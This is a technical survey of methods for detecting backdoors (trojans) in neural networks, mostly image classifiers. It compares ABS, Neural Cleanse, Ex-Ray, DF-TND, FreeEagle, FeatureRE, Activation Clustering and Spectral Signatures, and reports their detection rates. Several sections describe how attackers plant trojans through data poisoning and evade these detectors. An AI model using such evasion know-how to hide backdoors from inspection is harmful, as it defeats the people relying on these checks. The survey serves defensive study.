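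These figures exaggerate the difference because they measure different things. The figure for Neural Cleanse is the share of attempts in which it flagged the correct target label. The figure for ABS is an average of reconstruction scores, which measures how well the patches worked, not how many networks ABS would have flagged. Neural Cleanse would score almost perfectly on that measure even with clean networks, since it looks for triggers that work on nearly every image it uses. A fair comparison would give both detectors the same networks and count correct verdicts and false alarms.

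The size of the triggers also favoured ABS, as most covered about 6 percent of the image. On one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found every trigger covering up to 4 percent of the image, 40 percent of those covering 6 percent, and none that were larger. Wang and colleagues had found a higher limit for Neural Cleanse on traffic signs, at about 19 percent of the image. ABS also has a limit, which the defender sets through the maximum mask size. With the maximum at 6 percent of the image, its reconstruction score was 100 percent for triggers covering up to 10 percent but only 33 percent for those covering 14 percent. Raising the maximum restored the score.

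ABS has an advantage over Neural Cleanse when clean images are scarce, since Neural Cleanse performed far worse with ten images than with 50,000. ABS can also give a meaningful result for a network with only two labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues show in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) that Neural Cleanse cannot do this, because two mask sizes always lie equally far from their median. Its anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whether or not the network is infected.

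Liu, Lee and colleagues also report running times, with one image per label for both detectors.

| Network | ABS (seconds) | Neural Cleanse (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| German traffic signs, 110 layers | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| ImageNet, 16 layers | 4,920 | did not finish |
| Faces, 16 layers | 18,300 | did not finish in 96 hours |

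Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label, so it slows down as labels are added. ABS stimulates every neuron, then builds patches for only ten candidates. The stimulation accounts for nearly all of the five hours ABS took on the face network.

Dhonthi and colleagues try to shorten this step by grouping neurons with similar activations and stimulating one representative of each group. They expect a trojan's neurons to fall into the same group because they all have low activations on clean images. *Improving neural network trojan detection via network abstraction*, a Utrecht University thesis, tests a closely related approach on traffic-sign networks. Stimulating only the representatives matched or improved detection in every network tested, but saved time in only one.

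### Natural features that act like triggers

The patches for the clean CIFAR-10 networks that scored 80 percent all looked like antlers and made the networks label other pictures "deer." Most deer in the data set have antlers, so these networks had learned to rely on them, and adding antlers to a picture of something else had much the same effect as adding a trigger. The patch does change the output, but a detector that flags such a network raises a false alarm, because no attacker planted the weakness.

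Such features turned out to be common. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a clean ImageNet network in which a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, caused 78 percent of hummingbird images to be classified as juncos. They judged that up to 40 percent of the clean networks in the second round of the TrojAI competition had natural features that detectors could hardly tell from planted triggers. The round's images showed artificial traffic signs, and some classes were nearly identical. In one clean network, two classes were both blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and ABS reconstructed a patch resembling that symbol.

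This problem limits how far a defender can raise the maximum mask size. A larger maximum lets ABS find larger triggers, but also larger natural features. With a maximum of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks in that round.

Ex-Ray checks whether a patch found by ABS or another detector is natural or planted by examining which hidden channels the patch affects. Suppose a patch makes the network classify hummingbirds as juncos. The patch is natural if it works by adding the features that normally separate juncos from hummingbirds, but someone probably planted it if it works through other features.

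To find the channels that separate two sets of images, Ex-Ray exchanges activations between them. Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen hidden layer and h the part after it, so that h(g(x)) is the network's output for image x. A mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for each channel in that layer, where 0 leaves the channel alone and 1 exchanges it completely. For a hummingbird x and a junco y, Ex-Ray searches for the smallest M such that

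h((1 − M) · g(x) + M · g(y)) = junco

h((1 − M) · g(y) + M · g(x)) = hummingbird

The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can also change the label by suppressing hummingbird features, and a search for junco features alone would miss this.

Ex-Ray computes one mask for hummingbirds and juncos, and another for hummingbirds with and without the patch. To measure their overlap, it takes the smaller of the two mask values for each channel and adds these up. It then divides the overlap by the total of the smaller mask. In an invented layer of five channels, the mask for the two species might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If the patch's mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap and the smaller total are both 1.5, so the patch uses only natural differences. If the patch's mask is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2 out of 2, and Ex-Ray treats the patch as planted. A further check uses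 each mask to exchange channels between the other mask's pair of image sets, and counts the patch as natural if the labels still switch.

Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the method on TrojAI networks with two kinds of trigger, coloured polygons and photo filters. They deliberately allowed large masks, so that ABS would miss few trojans and raise many false alarms.

| Round and trigger | Infected networks flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray | Clean networks flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray |
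|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

Ex-Ray removed at least 78 percent of the false alarms in every row, but it also discarded between 15 and 30 percent of the correct detections. Liu, Shen and colleagues call this a small increase in missed trojans, though it might not seem small to a defender whose main concern is missing one.

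The errors follow from the method's premise. In one infected network, a strong difference between the attacked class and the target class was border color, red in one and white in the other. The attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as a natural difference. In one clean network, the two classes were so alike that an arbitrary speckled patch could switch the label without using any feature that separated them, and Ex-Ray classified this patch as a planted trigger.

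The competition's test sets provide stronger evidence, because IARPA ran the detectors on its own server and did not reveal which networks were infected. The competition ranks detectors by cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better detectors and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. By this measure, ABS with Ex-Ray came first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. The competition also reports the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen infected network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In rounds 2, 3 and 4, ABS alone reached 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55, while ABS with Ex-Ray reached 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. In round 4, the most difficult, single-neuron stimulation followed by trigger reconstruction therefore did little better than chance until Ex-Ray's second analysis of the hidden layers removed the natural features.

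*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the work, extends the method to triggers that are large or vary between images, such as reflections. The reported accuracy on these triggers is 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 to 70 percent for ABS, Neural Cleanse and one other detector.

### The one-neuron assumption

ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron can raise the target label's logit enough to change the output. The assumption can hold even if a trojan involves many neurons, as long as at least one of them is sufficient by itself. It fails when the neurons have an effect only in combination.

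A change to the earlier example shows why. Suppose that the logit of C depends on two neurons with activations a and b:

Z(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.06 · min(max(0, a − 50), max(0, b − 50))

If the trigger drives both neurons to 70, the logit of C is 1.3 and the network outputs C, as before. On a clean image, both activations are low. When ABS raises a, b stays low, so the minimum stays at zero and the logit of C stays at 0.1, however high a goes. Raising b alone doesn't change the logit either. The defender would have to stimulate both at once, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that stimulating groups would require little new code but a much larger search, and they leave open how to guess which neurons belong together.

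The ABS paper reports encouraging results against attackers who know how the detector works. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with an additional penalty that discouraged the trojan from standing out in individual neurons. They tried three versions of the penalty and strengthened it until accuracy on clean images had fallen by about 3 percentage points or the penalty had almost nothing left to reduce. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to examine 40 candidates instead of ten. A defender does not know in advance how many candidates are enough, and each additional one is another chance to mistake an ordinary feature, such as antlers, for a trojan in a clean network. The paper does not report how clean networks score with 40 candidates.

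Another group designed a trojan to get around the assumption. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a network that gives the attacker's output only when an image contains two separate shapes, and reports that it easily evades ABS. This trojan also requires a combination of features in the input, so it resembles the two-neuron example more closely than the penalised networks do. A simpler trojan with several triggers for the same label would also evade ABS, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020).

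### Later tests by other researchers

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) reported the first outside test of ABS, which supported the original results. The test used a new implementation of ABS on CIFAR-10 networks infected by the 2018 trojaning attack. ABS detected the infected networks with close to 100 percent accuracy, but did less well once the attacker had optimised the trojan to evade detection. The high accuracy is unsurprising because the 2018 attack builds its trigger around a neuron the attacker selects, and ABS looks for such neurons.

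Qiu and colleagues obtained very different results with ordinary poisoned training. They tested the released ABS code on two network designs, using CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs and a patch that covered 3.5 percent of the image. They poisoned 1.5, 11 or 50 percent of the training data, and the attack success rate was above 99 percent at each level. ABS detected the trojans only at 50 percent. At the lower levels, the reconstruction scores fell below the code's threshold of 88 percent and were about the same as in clean networks, so a different threshold would not have helped.

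This conflicts with the 2019 paper, which used poisoning levels of 1, 9 and 50 percent and reported scores near 100 for almost every trigger. Qiu and colleagues point out that the paper gives one score for all three levels without explaining how it combines them, and that only their own results at 50 percent match that score. The two studies agree if the published figures are the best of the three, but not if they are averages.

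The released code may explain part of the discrepancy. Yingqi Liu warns in the notes that the version for general use works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some network designs, so these limits may have caused the failures with traffic signs. But the code also failed on CIFAR-10, where they are a less likely explanation.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning changes individual neurons drastically, whereas lighter poisoning spreads the trojan over many neurons that have to act together. They did not measure this, but a second experiment is consistent with the hypothesis. They trained the trojan into clean networks while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. Poisoning half of the training data had made detection possible before, but now the infected networks scored almost the same as clean ones. On CIFAR-10, for example, the infected and clean networks scored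 56 and 58 percent in one design, and 22 and 21 percent in the other.

Attackers usually poison a few percent of the data or less, so the failure at low levels matters more in practice than the success at 50 percent. However, the competition version of ABS flagged about 90 percent of the infected TrojAI networks before Ex-Ray was applied. This version had a stronger search, tuned to catch as many infected networks as possible, and larger masks, but it also flagged a large share of the clean networks. Its high detection rate therefore does not show that ABS had found the neurons responsible for the trojans, since a natural feature in an infected network would also have led it to report an infection.

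## Can a neuron's preferred input reveal the trigger?

ABS sets a neuron's activation directly and observes the effect on the output. A defender can also work backwards from a neuron to the input that activates it most, using activation maximisation. The search starts from a blank image, random noise or an ordinary picture and uses gradients to change the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. It should produce a picture of vertical edges for a neuron that responds to them, and might produce the trigger for a trojan-related neuron. ABS uses a similar search in its confirmation step, but only on neurons that stimulation has already singled out.

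### The smallest pattern that excites a neuron

Tang and colleagues proposed running this search on every neuron in selected hidden layers and comparing the sizes of the resulting patterns. They reason that a small trigger is enough to activate a trojan-related neuron, so its pattern should be much smaller than a normal neuron's. If f(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the search minimises

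γ · |x| − |f(x)|²

where |x| is the sum of the absolute pixel values and γ is 0.01. The second term rewards a strong activation, and the first penalises every pixel that differs from zero. The search begins from a blank image, x = 0. For a convolutional filter, it adds up the activations of several neurons before squaring.

Suppose a trojan-related neuron has a weight of 1 on each of four pixels, a normal neuron has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels, and both have a bias of 0.1. On the blank image, both activations are 0.1. Raising a pixel increases the squared activation at a rate of twice the activation times the weight, which is 0.2 for the trojan-related neuron and 0.02 for the normal one. Both rates exceed the penalty of 0.01, so the search raises every pixel that each neuron reads. If pixel values cannot exceed 1, the patterns have sizes of 4 and 100, and the defender would suspect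 the trojan-related neuron.

The same arithmetic shows two problems. First, the rate is zero for any neuron that outputs zero on the blank image, so the search never starts. Trojan-related neurons are often inactive without the trigger. Second, the size of a pattern depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Dividing the normal neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but the rate falls to 0.0002, which is below the penalty. The image then stays blank, so the normal neuron has the smallest possible pattern.

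Tang and colleagues present one preliminary picture as evidence, showing the pattern for a single neuron in the module they added. The pattern is in the same place as the trigger, but this is weak support because the module receives only a patch of four by four pixels, so the pattern could not have appeared anywhere else. They give no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they did not try the method on a network trained on poisoned data, where trojan and normal functions may share neurons. They left further development to future work.

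### A detector that needs no images

In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a complete detector, DF-TND, on activation maximisation and tested it on networks trained on poisoned data. DF-TND needs the network's weights but no images from the network's task, because the search for an input can start from random noise. The first author, Ren Wang, is not the Bolun Wang who led *Neural Cleanse*.

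DF-TND examines the last hidden layer before the fully connected ones. Like Neural Cleanse, it uses a mask m and a pattern Δ to replace part of a starting image x, which gives a changed image x′. It searches for the mask, the pattern and a set of weights w that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x′) − λ · |m|

Here rᵢ(x′) is the activation of neuron i in the examined layer, and the weights w are non-negative and sum to one. The second term keeps the changed area small. The formula contains no label, so DF-TND runs one search per starting image, whereas Neural Cleanse runs one per label.

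Because the search adjusts the weights w, the defender does not have to choose a neuron. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 5 and 3 and start with equal weights of 0.33. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of each neuron's activation to its weight, which gives 0.53, 0.83 and 0.63. It then subtracts 0.33 from each so that the weights add up to one again, leaving 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the activations stay the same, further steps move all the weight to the second neuron. The search therefore concentrates on whichever neurons a small change to the image can excite most, and Ren Wang and colleagues expect these to be trojan-related in an infected network.

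Clean networks also have neurons that a suitable picture can excite, so DF-TND checks what the change does to the output. For each label k, it computes the average rise in the logit over N starting images:

L(k) = (1/N) · Σⱼ [logitₖ(x′ⱼ) − logitₖ(xⱼ)]

If L(k) reaches a threshold, the detector reports a trojan with target label k. In one infected network, the target label's logit rose by at least 600 for each of ten starting images, while no logit in a clean network rose by more than 10. With any threshold between 55 and 400, the detector caught more than 85 percent of the infected networks and passed more than 90 percent of the clean ones.

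Ren Wang and colleagues tested DF-TND on ten infected and ten clean networks, using CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine classes. When the search started from clean images, the chance that an infected network scored higher than a clean one was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on ImageNet. When it started from noise, the chance was 0.99 on both. Ten networks of each kind form only 100 pairs, so one misordered pair would lower the figure by 0.01.

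Weaker attacks were harder to detect.

| Training data poisoned (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Chance that an infected network scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 82 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 99 | 0.99 |

The result at 1 percent is encouraging because Qiu and colleagues found ABS ineffective at 1.5 and 11 percent, though with different networks and triggers. DF-TND also reached 0.92 against a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker alters pictures of deer so that their hidden representations resemble those of airplanes.

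The patterns that DF-TND found in the infected networks often had the trigger's shape, while those in clean networks looked like noise. The colour and position could differ from the trigger's. Ren Wang and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which applies the same filter at every position.

A second detector, the only one with results broken down by network design, needs a few clean images per class. For each label, it finds one change that alters the predictions for images of all other classes, and a separate change for each image that moves it to the label. If the label is a trojan's target, both kinds of change should exploit the same shortcut and produce similar hidden representations. With a fixed similarity threshold, the detector judged 166 of 170 networks correctly, with no errors on ResNet-50 and two each on VGG16 and AlexNet. When it used the outlier test from Neural Cleanse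 instead, it judged 141 correctly. This is the fairer figure to compare with Neural Cleanse's own 102, because both methods then use the same rule.

### Class representations in FreeEagle

Both of Ren Wang and colleagues' detectors represent a trigger as a mask and a pixel pattern, which suits a fixed patch. A photo filter changes each image differently, so no single pattern reproduces it. Some trojans also work on only one source class. For example, a trigger might make the network misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on yield signs. An attacker can do this by adding triggered images of other classes to the training data with their correct labels. A search for a pattern that works on every image may then find nothing.

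Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeEagle*, avoid reconstructing the trigger. They divide the network at a hidden layer and argue that the first part converts any kind of trigger into hidden features, while the second part gives those features priority over the features of the source classes. Their detector examines only the second part and needs no images. If h is the second part, the detector searches for a hidden representation z for each label c that minimises

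ℓ(c, h(z)) + λ · ‖z‖

where ℓ is the loss for failing to output c, ‖z‖ is the length of the vector z, and λ is 0.005. This resembles activation maximisation for an output label, except that the search changes hidden activations instead of pixels. If the layer follows a ReLU, the search keeps every value at zero or above, as in a real representation. It runs twice for each label and averages the two results.

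The detector then feeds each class's representation into h and records the probabilities of the other labels. For a trigger to override the features of a stop sign, training has to weaken the influence of those features. Fu and colleagues expect this to leave the target label with a slightly raised probability even when no trigger is present, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.00001. They average the probability that each label receives from the other classes' representations and look for an outlier with the index

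(largest average − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. The following averages are invented.

| Network with five labels | Averages (thousandths) | Index | Distance from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with two similar classes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Infected, strong effect | 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Infected, weak effect | 1, 2, 3, 6, 6 | 0 | 1 |

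Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, raise each other's probabilities in clean networks too. In the last row, the trojan raises a second label to the same level, so neither stands out and the index falls. The detector therefore scores a network by how far its index is above or below a typical clean value, which Fu and colleagues set to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale digits. Choosing that value requires some experience with clean networks but no images.

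Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with DF-TND and several detectors that use images. They set each detector's threshold on 30 percent of the networks, separately for each combination of data set and trojan, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the percentage of infected networks detected when at most 5 percent of clean networks caused a false alarm. "Any class" means the trojan works on images of every class.

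| Task and network | DF-TND: patch, any class | Filter, any class | Patch, one source class | FreeEagle: patch, any class | Filter, any class | Patch, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, GoogLeNet | 23 | 31 | 19 | 99 | 100 | 89 |
| ImageNet (20 classes), ResNet-50 | 76 | 90 | 18 | 99 | 99 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 85 | 71 |
| Handwritten digits, 7 layers | 5 | 0 | 4 | 97 | 79 | 78 |

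DF-TND's near-perfect result on twenty networks did not carry over to other designs. When Fu and colleagues tested it, it worked well only on ResNet-50, which Ren Wang and colleagues had used for their illustrations. Fu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow better reconstructions of the image, but each network had its own data set, so the effect of depth cannot be separated from that of the data. They also ran DF-TND with its default settings, and adjusting these might have improved its results.

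FreeEagle's own figures depend on the defender knowing which kind of trojan to expect when setting the threshold. Using a single threshold for all data sets and trojans is closer to the situation of someone inspecting an unfamiliar network. With a single threshold, FreeEagle detected 65 percent of the infected networks, compared with 28 percent for Neural Cleanse, 21 percent for ABS and 11 percent for DF-TND.

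FreeEagle also handled triggers that have no fixed appearance. It detected 62 percent of the networks whose trigger was a green meadow in a picture of a sheep, and 86 percent of those whose trigger was an image combining features of two classes, such as a car and a frog. ABS detected 31 and 16 percent, respectively. FreeEagle works less well when there are few labels, because an outlier is harder to recognise among few values.

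Fu and colleagues also designed an attack to break the premise of their own detector. They trained the first part of the network to give triggered images almost the same hidden representations as clean images of the target class, then trained the second part on clean data only, so that it had no trigger features to give extra weight to. Detection on traffic signs fell from 99 to 44 percent when attacker and defender both used the tenth layer. But at that layer the attack succeeded on only about 5 percent of triggered images, so there was little backdoor behaviour left to detect.

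### Reconstructing the trigger in feature space

FreeEagle can point to a target label but does not identify the trojan-related neurons. FeatureRE tries to find both. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observe that a trigger works whatever else the image shows. They infer that the trojan-related neurons take about the same values for every triggered image, while the other neurons vary with the image's content.

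In a layer of three neurons, suppose the trigger always sets the third activation to 7. Triggered images could then produce (1, 4, 7) or (5, 2, 7), and all their representations lie on a flat plane at height 7. In larger layers, Zhenting Wang and colleagues call the corresponding set a hyperplane. A mask m selects the neurons and t holds their fixed values, so the set contains every representation a for which

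m · a = m · t

(Strictly, this is a hyperplane only if the mask selects one neuron, since each additional fixed value removes another dimension.)

To support the idea, they plotted representations from CIFAR-10 networks infected by six different attacks. They selected the 3 percent of neurons that contributed most to the trojan's behaviour and found that the combined size of these neurons' activations was similar for most triggered images. This is consistent with a hyperplane but does not prove one, because different activations, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3), can have the same combined size.

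FeatureRE searches for the mask together with a transformation F, which a small image-processing network carries out. F can bend or recolour an image as well as add a patch. With g as the part of the network up to the examined layer and h as the part after it, the search minimises the loss for failing to output a suspected label y,

ℓ(y, h((1 − m) · g(x) + m · t))

where t is the average of g(F(x)) over a set of clean images. This takes the hidden representation of a clean image and overwrites the selected neurons with the values that transformed images typically produce.

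The search has three limits. The transformed images must stay close to the originals, because attackers usually want a trigger that people will not notice. The mask may cover at most 5 percent of the layer. The hyperplane constraint requires each selected activation to be nearly the same for all transformed images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. Without F, the search could settle on activations that no image would produce.

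FeatureRE reports a trojan if the overwritten representations produce the label y more than 80 percent of the time. It then uses symmetric feature differencing, which developed from Ex-Ray, to exclude natural weaknesses. The 80 percent test shows that the selected neurons can cause the output, but not directly that F works as a trigger, because the test does not run whole transformed images through the network.

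Zhenting Wang and colleagues compared the method with ABS and with K-Arm, which searches for a trigger in the image itself. Each row covers 20 infected CIFAR-10 networks, and the detectors had ten clean images per class.

| Trigger | Detected by K-Arm | Detected by ABS | Detected by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| Slight warping of the image | 9 | 11 | 18 |
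| Different pattern for each image | 2 | 3 | 19 |

FeatureRE raised one false alarm among 20 clean networks in each comparison, and the other two raised none. FeatureRE's advantage is small for patches and very large for triggers that change with the image. Unlike FreeEagle, it needs clean images, and its accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than ten per class. Its average accuracy was 94.75 percent at the last convolutional layer but 86.5 percent at the ninth, probably because later layers separate different features more clearly. FreeEagle examines earlier layers, partly to leave an attacker fewer layers in which to hide the trojan before the examined one.

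Zhenting Wang and colleagues also used the selected neurons to repair infected networks. Reversing the sign of these neurons' activations reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76 to 0.26 percent and barely changed clean accuracy. This is more specific evidence that the neurons cause the trojan behavior than *Fine-Pruning* provided, because it involves about 5 percent of a layer instead of more than two thirds. When they limited the selection to 1 percent in networks with a warping trigger, the attack still succeeded 57.75 percent of the time, so those trojans also relied on other neurons.

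An attacker who controls training can weaken the pattern that FeatureRE looks for. Zhenting Wang and colleagues added a penalty that made the trojan's features interact with the normal ones. This lowered detection accuracy from 98 to 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. It also lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100 to 93.67 percent and clean accuracy from 94.34 to 87.36 percent. A buyer might notice the loss of clean accuracy if the seller had advertised the usual accuracy for the task.

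## What do the activations of a whole layer reveal?

FeatureRE must identify which neurons carry a trojan before it can test them. A defender can skip that step by comparing whole hidden representations. This works, however many neurons the trojan uses, if the vectors from poisoned inputs form a separate group from those of clean inputs with the same label. Researchers call this premise latent separability, and detectors have relied on it since 2018.

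### Splitting each class in two

Activation Clustering is meant for a defender who trains a network on data from an untrusted source and wants to find the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues reason that the network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons, and that the activations should reflect this. For example, the network labels a genuine speed limit sign based on the features of speed limit signs, but it gives a poisoned stop sign the same label based on the features of stop signs plus the trigger.

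The defender trains the network on all the data, passes every training example through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The method then processes the activations for each label separately. Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so it first reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. It then runs k-means clustering with k = 2, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

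The algorithm returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. The score is the number of examples that receive their given label, divided by the number that receive the most common other label. If 5 supposed speed limits come out as speed limits and 140 as stop signs, the score is 0.04. A score below 1 suggests poisoning.
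- Relative size compares the two groups. A clean class should split roughly in half, while a poisoned class should split into a large genuine group and a small poisoned one.
- The silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. It compares a point's average distance from its own group, say 2, with its average distance from the other group, say 8, and gives (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. The average over all points is near 0 when the groups overlap.

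They applied the tests to ten classes of handwritten digits, American traffic signs and film reviews, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0–0.13 | 3.54–315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller group (%) | 9–29 | 30–47 |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |

Only reclassification separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin, and it requires training another network. The silhouette scores overlap, and the size test almost fails on a class of warning signs in which 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, because some clean classes split just as unevenly.

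With 10 percent of the digits poisoned, clustering the activations assigned 99.97 percent of the examples to the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6 percent accurate, so the network's training had made the difference between the groups much clearer. On the traffic signs and film reviews, clustering the activations made no errors. The signs were a fairly easy case, since at least 15 percent of the attacked class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues couldn't implant that trojan with 10 percent or less.

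To test whether a class with natural subgroups would split along those lines instead, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The accuracy was still 99.9 percent. They suggest that the network must distinguish a 4 from the merged class but need not distinguish a 7 from an 8, and their plots show the poisoned examples close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. If this is correct, the method partly detects mislabelled images rather than triggers, and it should be weaker against clean-label attacks, where no image is mislabelled.

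### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace clustering with a score for each example. Let R(xᵢ) be the hidden representation of example i, and let R̄ be the average representation of all examples with the same label. Subtracting R̄ from every representation centres the points on zero. The method then finds the top singular vector v, the direction of length one along which the centred points vary most. The score is

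τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

This is the squared distance from the average, measured only along v.

Suppose a label has 95 clean examples at (1, 0) and 5 poisoned ones at (1, 4). Their average is (1, 0.2), so the centred points are (0, −0.2) and (0, 3.8). The points vary only in the second coordinate, so v = (0, 1). Each clean example scores 0.2² = 0.04, and each poisoned one scores 3.8² = 14.44.

The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The method removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from every label, and the defender retrains the network on the rest. With a bound of 5, the method would remove all the poisoned examples and two clean ones, plus seven examples from each unpoisoned label.

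Whether v points towards the poisoned examples depends on how much the clean ones vary. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance d apart, the gap contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)d². In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76. Suppose about half of the clean examples are at (0, 0) and half at (2, 0). Their horizontal variance of about 0.95 exceeds 0.76, so v becomes horizontal. The clean examples then score about 1 and the poisoned ones about 0, so the method would remove only clean data.

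Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this doesn't happen. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

then some threshold along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean group above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned group below it. With σ = 1, the averages must be about 11 units apart when 5 percent of the examples are poisoned, and about 24 units apart when 1 percent are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It does show why light poisoning is harder to find, and light poisoning can be enough for an attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that always succeeded with 1 percent of the data poisoned.

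In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the triggers were single pixels or small shapes. Each label had 5,000 clean images, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned ones to the target label. The table shows three of the attacks. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data assigns the target label to the same triggered images.

| Target label | Poisoned images | Attack success before removal (%) | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining (%) | Clean network (%) |
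|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The method missed the most images where the trojan was weakest, but those were too few to implant it again. The bird and cat rows appear to show single-pixel attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well. Tran and colleagues still removed at least 77 percent of the poisoned images, which suggests that the separation is weaker there but still usable.

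They also combined cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the clean examples more varied. The method still removed every poisoned image from that class. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the method needed the hidden representations, because the same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned images.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures are both sample-level methods that need the poisoned training data, so they do not determine whether a downloaded network is infected.

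### Attacks without separation

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade their method. In their setting, the attacker can change the data but has no control over training. To evade detection, the attacker would have to make poisoned examples resemble the target class inside whatever network the defender trains.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that bypass existing defences based on separation and require only poisoned data. The attacks add some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the output. They also plant the trigger asymmetrically, which makes the poisoned representations more diverse and raises the attack success rate. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate and hardly reduced clean accuracy.

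Spectral Signatures is sensitive to such an attack. In the earlier calculation, if the poisoned examples move from (1, 4) to (1, 0.4), the variance that the gap contributes falls a hundredfold, from 0.76 to 0.0076. Even slight variation among the clean examples in another direction is then enough to turn v away from the poisoned examples.

Separation can also fail when the attacker makes no effort to prevent it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plots the representations of clean and triggered images in several infected CIFAR-10 networks. With a trigger blended into the whole image, the two groups separated in a ResNet-18 network but not in a GoogLeNet one. Whether the same kind of attack produces separate groups can therefore depend on the network's design.

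Activation Clustering's silhouette test also fails on weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to triggers that other detectors had found in normally trained networks. Sets that contained triggered images had about the same silhouette scores as clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. The method wasn't intended for this case, because the networks had never trained on those triggers, but the result shows that a trigger can work without producing a separate group of activations.

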